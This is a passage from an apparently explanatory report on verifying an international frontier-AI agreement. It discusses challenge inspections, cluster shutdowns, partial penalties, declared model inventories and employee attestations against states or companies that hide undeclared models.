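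If the answer is unsatisfactory, Baker and colleagues would concentrate the usual checks on the suspicious site or team. For a missing model, the verifier might interview every storage administrator instead of a sample. More intrusive checks could then let the verifier learn more than a yes or no from each test or, in an extreme case, read the company's code. Scher also suggests international search warrants for homes, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. Such a warrant could cover a drive that data centre inspections would not.

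The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. While inspectors wait, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The draft doesn't mention network traffic, so someone could send K-01 elsewhere over the network before inspectors got in. The Executive Council must also approve each inspection by consensus. Since its first members would be the United States and China, either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no member has ever requested one.

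In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues say the verifier could demand that a party switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a price they use in another calculation, pausing the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would cost $480,000 a day in computing, not counting lost customers. The pause would show that nobody was running the undeclared model on those chips. It wouldn't stop anyone from copying the file or running it on a hidden server, so a pause makes more sense when a verifier suspects that a dangerous model is in use than when an old backup turns up.

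Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous violations. Suppose a party has ten unexplained omissions, each with a 30% chance of being deliberate. If the enforcers act only when they are 90% sure, they will never penalize the party. If they impose 30% of the full penalty for each omission, the total will equal three full penalties. Partial penalties discourage a party from breaking the agreement in many small steps, but they also punish honest parties for mistakes. For a first omission, extra inspections would be fairer than a fine.

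### Whether an uncheckable list is worse than none

Asking for a list that nobody can check might do more harm than good. Suppose two countries each have 40 frontier models. One declares all 40 and says where they are, while the other declares 30. The honest country has given its rival a list of targets and accepted limits on every model it owns. The dishonest one has given away less and kept ten models free of restrictions, yet both appear to have complied. Baker and colleagues make the related point that, with AI rules in general, states may refuse to restrain themselves if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same.

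However, a false declaration gives insiders a specific claim to contradict. Without a declaration, an engineer who knows about a secret model may not be sure that keeping it breaks any rule, whereas a declared list only has to be compared with what is on the company's disks. Enforcers also have an easier case to prove, because they only have to show that the model existed on the declaration date and wasn't on the list, not what its owner planned to do with it.

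Scher applies the same reasoning to research bans. High-risk organisations would regularly submit statements signed by, for example, five or more employees from different divisions, confirming that no banned research was under way or planned. The proposal is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts and sets criminal penalties for false statements. Scher also notes that requiring researchers to register their plans makes it harder for violators to claim ignorance. The people who run storage, training and security could similarly sign an inventory, so that a large omission would succeed only if all of them lied.

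Scher considers such statements inexpensive but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Like certificates of deletion, they would deter hardly anyone if the government itself had ordered the deception. The reply to the sceptics is therefore strongest for companies in countries with independent courts and for omitted models that hundreds of people helped to train, and much weaker for a copy that only three officials know about.

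Sealing the entries would make declaring less risky for honest parties, since rivals would see only the few entries that the verifier opened. The remaining danger is that governments would trust an unchallenged declaration too much. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cautions that self-reporting by developers doesn't replace outside oversight. An agreement could guard against misplaced trust by stating that no inspection or limit on chips may lapse just because nobody has disputed a party's list.
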